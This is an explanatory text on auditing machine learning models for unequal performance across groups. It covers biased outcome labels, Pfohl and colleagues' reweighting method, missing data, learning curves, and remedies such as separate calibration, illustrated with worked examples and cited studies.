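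A third cause is that the training data contains too few examples of the subgroup. In *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning*, Petersen, Holm and colleagues (2023) describe chest X-ray models that did better for either sex when the training data included more of that sex. But for some conditions, including collapsed lungs, the models did worse on women even when trained only on women. Petersen and colleagues suggest that breast tissue makes these X-rays harder to read, so the same dataset may contain two causes.

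Finally, the recorded outcome may be biased. One commercial program predicted patients' medical costs to decide who needed extra care. Because hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, the program underestimated Black patients' needs. Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues note that the program predicted costs equally well for both groups, so an audit of its errors would have found no gap (*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*, 2025).

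Random mistakes in the recorded outcomes can create a false gap. Suppose a model is right about 90% of people in two groups, but 10% of one group's yes/no outcomes are recorded incorrectly at random. The model's measured accuracy for that group will be 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%.

If the recorded outcomes are correct, a group's average squared error has three parts:

expected error = noise + bias² + variance

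Noise is the error that even the best possible model would make with the same attributes. Bias is the difference between the best model's predictions and the average prediction of models trained on many different samples. Variance is how much those models' predictions differ from each other. (In FairTree, bias and variance describe one model's errors across people.) Outcomes that are hard to predict and missing information increase the noise. Having few training examples from one group increases that group's variance, and also its bias if the model is too simple to fit both groups.

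### Why the best possible model can have a gap

Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that equal performance is an unreliable measure of fairness because the noise can differ between groups. Even the best possible model will usually perform unequally if the groups' data differ.

Suppose a model predicts a disease from a blood test. In both groups, 10% of people with a low reading and 60% of people with a high reading have the disease. The best model predicts "no" for low readings and "yes" for high ones:

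| | Error rate | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low reading | 10% | 800 people, 80 errors | 200 people, 20 errors |
| High reading | 40% | 200 people, 80 errors | 800 people, 320 errors |
| Total | | 160 errors (16%) | 340 errors (34%) |

The gap is 18 points, although no model that uses only the reading could make fewer errors in either group. The model detects 60% of the sick people in group A and 96% in group B, and it gives false alarms to 10% and 64% of the healthy people, respectively. But the gap is zero among people with the same reading.

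This is an example of covariate shift, in which some attributes are more common in one group, but people with the same attributes have the same risk in both. In outcome shift, the attributes are equally common in both groups, but people with the same attributes have a different risk depending on their group, for instance because of an unrecorded cause. In label shift, the outcome is more common in one group, but people with the same outcome have similar attributes in both. For example, a disease might be more common in one group but cause the same symptoms in both.

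Pfohl and colleagues worked out which comparisons should show no gap in each case:

| Type of shift | Compare people with the same... | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | attributes | The model doesn't use group membership, or is the best possible |
| Label shift | true outcome | The model doesn't use group membership |
| Outcome shift | risk score | The model uses group membership and is the best possible |

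Comparing people with the same risk score also works for the other two types if the model meets the condition in the last row.

Using group membership can make a model more accurate overall but less equal across groups. Suppose a test is positive for 80% of sick people and 20% of healthy people, and that half of group A but 10% of group B is sick. A model that follows the test is 80% accurate and detects 80% of the sick in both groups. But in group B, only 31% of people who test positive are sick, so predicting "no" for everyone is more accurate, at 90%. The most accurate model that uses group membership would detect 80% of the sick in group A and none in group B.

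*Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* reports accuracy ranging from 61% to 92% across subgroups, while the share of patients with the condition ranged from 8% to 61%. It argues that this share can't fully explain the disparities, because sensitivity also differed significantly in 7 of the 15 subgroups. That is reasonable, but sensitivity can differ even when the model is the best possible, as the blood test example shows, so the result doesn't prove that the model was at fault.

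### Weighting people to make groups comparable

With many attributes, few people match exactly. Pfohl and colleagues instead weight the whole population to resemble the group. Each person's weight is the estimated probability that someone with the same attributes belongs to the group. The auditor then calculates

remaining gap = group's error rate − error rate in the weighted population

In the blood test example, the weights for group B are 0.2 for people with low readings and 0.8 for people with high readings. The weighted error rate is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 40% = 34%, the same as group B's own rate, so no gap remains. The auditor can also weight people by their true outcomes or risk scores.

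The method generally gave the expected results on simulated data. Pfohl and colleagues then applied it to two models, using Californian census data on six racial and ethnic groups. One model predicted whether each of about 950,000 workers earned more than $50,000. The other predicted whether each of about 729,000 low-income people under 66 had public health insurance.

For income, adding race and ethnicity improved the predictions only slightly, and differences in the other attributes explained much of the gaps. This suggests covariate shift was the main cause. For insurance, adding race and ethnicity helped nearly every group, and the other attributes generally didn't explain the gaps. People with the same recorded attributes therefore had different chances of being insured depending on their group.

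The smallest group, which combined Native Americans and Pacific Islanders, had a different problem. Its predicted chances of a high income didn't match the actual rates. A separate model for the group fixed this, but adding race and ethnicity to the shared model did not, possibly because the group made up less than 1% of the data.

The method can also hide a bad model, as Pfohl and colleagues warn. If the blood test model predicted "no" for everyone with a high reading, it would be wrong for 60% of them in both groups. The overall error rate would be 20% in group A and 50% in group B, and the method would attribute the whole gap to the difference in readings between the groups. Errors may therefore be avoidable even when the remaining gap is zero.

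### When the data leave people out

All these comparisons can fail if the people in the data differ from the people the model is for, depending on why people are missing. If inclusion depends only on group membership and recorded attributes, the best model that uses both will still predict correctly for everyone. If inclusion depends on the outcome and either of these, the model can be wrong in ways that don't show in the data.

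In one of Pfohl and colleagues' simulations, the data included 80% of people without the outcome. They included 50% of those with it in one group, but only 25% in the other. Consider people in both groups whose true risk is 50%. In the data, their risk appears to be

first group: 0.5 × 0.5 / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 38%

second group: 0.5 × 0.25 / (0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 24%

A model trained on these data would underestimate risk for both groups, and more so for the second. But its predictions would match the recorded outcomes in both, so comparing people with the same risk score would show no problem. Weighting can't fix this either, because the missing people aren't in the data. The auditor has to find out from other sources how people entered the dataset.

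### Why an explained gap can still matter

A gap can still do harm after it has been explained. In the blood test example, 64% of healthy people in group B get a false alarm and may undergo treatment they don't need. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that even accurate models can do harm, and that fairness depends on how people use the predictions.

How hard a group is to predict also depends on which attributes someone chose to record. If doctors could add a second test that separated the sick from the healthy among people with high readings, the gap would shrink. Blattner and Nelson estimate that making credit scores equally precise would reduce differences in mortgage approval rates by up to half. They also point out that the problem can perpetuate itself, because people who can't get credit now will have less information in their files later.

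An organisation could excuse poor data collection by saying that a group is hard to predict. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) explains why extra data from a group sometimes makes little difference, and warns that others could misuse this finding to avoid investing in data on marginalised groups. An auditor who calls a gap unavoidable should say which additional attributes someone could collect and whether anyone has tried.

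### Finding the cause

A simple test is to add group membership to the model, or train a separate model for each group. If predictions for the group improve on held-out data, the existing attributes lacked information that group membership provides. If they don't improve, membership may add nothing, the attributes may already reveal membership (as chest X-rays reveal sex), or the group may be too small. In preliminary tests by Chen and colleagues, separate models made more errors in every group because each had less data to learn from.

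This test isn't safe if the recorded outcome is biased. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) reports experiments that relabeled 25% of one group's positive cases as negative in medical image datasets. The models performed significantly worse only where the groups were easy to distinguish in the images. Otherwise, they mostly learned the correct pattern from the other group. Giving a model group membership could therefore help it learn the bias.

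To test for thin representation, the auditor can train the model on samples of increasing size and plot each group's error rate. These learning curves usually follow a formula such as

error rate = a × n^(−b) + c

where n is the number of training cases from the group and c is the error that would remain with unlimited data. Suppose a is 2, b is 0.5 and c is 10% for both groups. A group with 400 cases has an error rate of 20%, and one with 10,000 has 12%. Increasing the smaller group to 1,600 cases would lower its rate to 15% and narrow the gap from 8 points to 3. If c differs between the groups, part of the gap will remain however much data the auditor adds.

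When Chen and colleagues increased the training set for an income prediction model from 1,000 to 10,000 people, the gap in false negative rates between men and women fell by 40%. But their learning curves suggest that even unlimited data would leave gaps of about 4 percentage points in false negative rates and 8 in false positive rates. These figures are rough, because the level where each curve flattens out is hard to estimate from limited data.

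Errors shared by two very different models, or a low retest rate, also suggest that the answers are hard to predict from the available data. But none of these tests can detect a biased outcome, because they all treat the recorded outcome as correct. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* makes a similar point about medical costs, which would have passed a conventional validity check. To detect such bias, the auditor needs another measure of what the model is meant to predict, and usually help from experts in the field.

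Gulamali and colleagues propose a method for comparing several possible outcomes. It estimates how many cases a neural network needs to learn the patterns in each group's data. They applied it to the patients at highest risk. When they defined risk by total cost, the estimates for Black and white patients differed by a factor of about 1.4. When they defined it by the number of active chronic conditions, the difference wasn't significant, which suggests that the high-risk patients in the two groups were more alike. The method needed only 1,024 patients, but the researchers already knew that cost was the biased outcome. Groups can also have different illnesses, so a difference in the estimates doesn't prove bias by itself.

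### Choosing a remedy

Adding more data from an underrepresented group doesn't always work, though it is the obvious remedy. In *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (2026), adding intensive care records improved one hospital's predictions overall and for white patients, but sometimes made them significantly worse for Black patients, even when the added records came from the same hospital. Duplicating existing records is even less promising. *Sex-Based Performance Disparities in Machine Learning Algorithms for Cardiac Disease Prediction* reports that oversampling women left the gap in place because it gave the model no new information.

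If the model lacks information, the organisation should collect new attributes, and the model's errors can help identify which ones. Among people in managerial jobs who earned more than $50,000, Chen and colleagues' model missed 41% of the women but only 16% of the men. The researchers suggest that dividing managerial jobs into more specific categories could help.

Adding attributes to a model can do harm when the recorded outcome is biased. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) gives the example of predicting arrests as a substitute for crimes. Suppose two people have the same arrest record, but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. That person has probably committed fewer crimes, because the police there catch a larger share of crimes. A model that includes the neighbourhood will predict future arrests better, but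 it will wrongly rate this person as more likely to commit a crime. The remedy is to predict an outcome that measures crime more accurately or to leave the neighbourhood out.

A model can also abstain and leave uncertain cases to a person. If the blood test model abstained on high readings, its error rate would be 10% in both groups. But it would make predictions for 80% of group A and only 20% of group B, so most of group B would depend on a doctor's unaided judgement. Abstention can also widen the gap. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) demonstrated that it can even lower accuracy for the groups that already have the worst predictions, and *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) reports the same problem. This can happen if the model is more confident in its mistakes about a group than in its correct predictions.

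Finally, an organisation can adjust the predictions separately for each group. If the goal is equal error rates and one group is harder to predict, the easiest way is to make the other group's predictions worse. In the blood test example, the model would have to make 180 more mistakes in group A. Petersen and colleagues consider such "leveling down" especially undesirable in medicine.

### Separate calibration in a Pew survey

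Adjusting by group can also fail because the groups are small. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data*, used a Pew Research Center survey of 4,591 American adults to predict, on a five-point scale, how positive or negative people expected AI's impact to be. They divided people into 12 groups by race and education.

The study's models returned a set of likely answers for each person instead of a single one. Calibration determines the threshold for including an answer so that about 90% of the sets contain the person's true answer. This share is called coverage, and the gap in this study is the highest group coverage minus the lowest.

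Rafe and Das compared a shared threshold with a separate one for each group. They also tried a compromise, which averages the two and gives a group's own threshold more weight if the group is larger. They repeated the test on 100 random splits of the data. These are the results for the strongest model:

| | Shared threshold | Separate thresholds | Compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap within a split | 13.5 points | 14.7 points | 13.3 points |
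| Average number of answers in a set | 3.24 | 3.28 | 3.25 |
| Lowest and highest group coverage, averaged over all splits | 86.7% and 92.3% | 89.7% and 93.5% | 89.5% and 92.9% |

Separate calibration slightly widened the average gap within a split. Rafe and Das attribute this to thresholds based on too few people, as few as 32 in the smallest group, combined with differences in the model's confidence between groups. But for a model that gave everyone the same prediction, separate thresholds narrowed the gap from 13.8 to 10.9 points.

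The last row of the table is more favourable to separate calibration. Averaged over all the splits, separate calibration brought the groups' coverage closer together and raised coverage for Black college graduates from 86.7% to 92.5%. The gap within a split includes a lot of chance variation. With about 30 people in the smallest test group and 350 in the largest, the gap would average roughly 12 points even if every group's true coverage were 90%. The study is therefore better evidence that separate thresholds are unstable than that they are unfair. Instability is still a problem, because an organisation usually calibrates its model only once.

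### Attributes that predict errors without causing them

The attribute that best predicts a model's errors may not cause them, so a remedy based on it may be misdirected. An overlapping attribute may be responsible, as with income and contacts earlier. In an example from Petersen and colleagues, a model seems worse for women only because more of them are elderly.

Adjusting for age would solve this, but only if the data include age. In a network study, students who joined late might have few recorded contacts and few earlier answers. If the missing answers cause the model's errors, having few contacts will still predict those errors, but recording more contacts won't reduce them. The best test of a suspected cause is to change it and check whether the errors decrease, for example by collecting the missing answers from some of these students.

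A remedy based on a data-derived subgroup can also miss the people it is meant to help. In the Dutch student grant audit, an adjustment for the cluster with the most high-risk students would have missed most of the students with a non-European background.

The opposite risk is that the subgroup brings a protected attribute back into the decision. *Robust Mixture Models for Algorithmic Fairness Under Latent Heterogeneity* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that trains several models without sensitive attributes such as race, but uses those attributes to decide how much weight each model gets for each person. On three datasets, this reduced the squared error in the worst-off group compared with other methods that kept sensitive attributes out of the predictions. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the attributes still influence the predictions through the weights. Two people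 who differ only in race could therefore get different results, which may be unlawful in areas such as lending or hiring.
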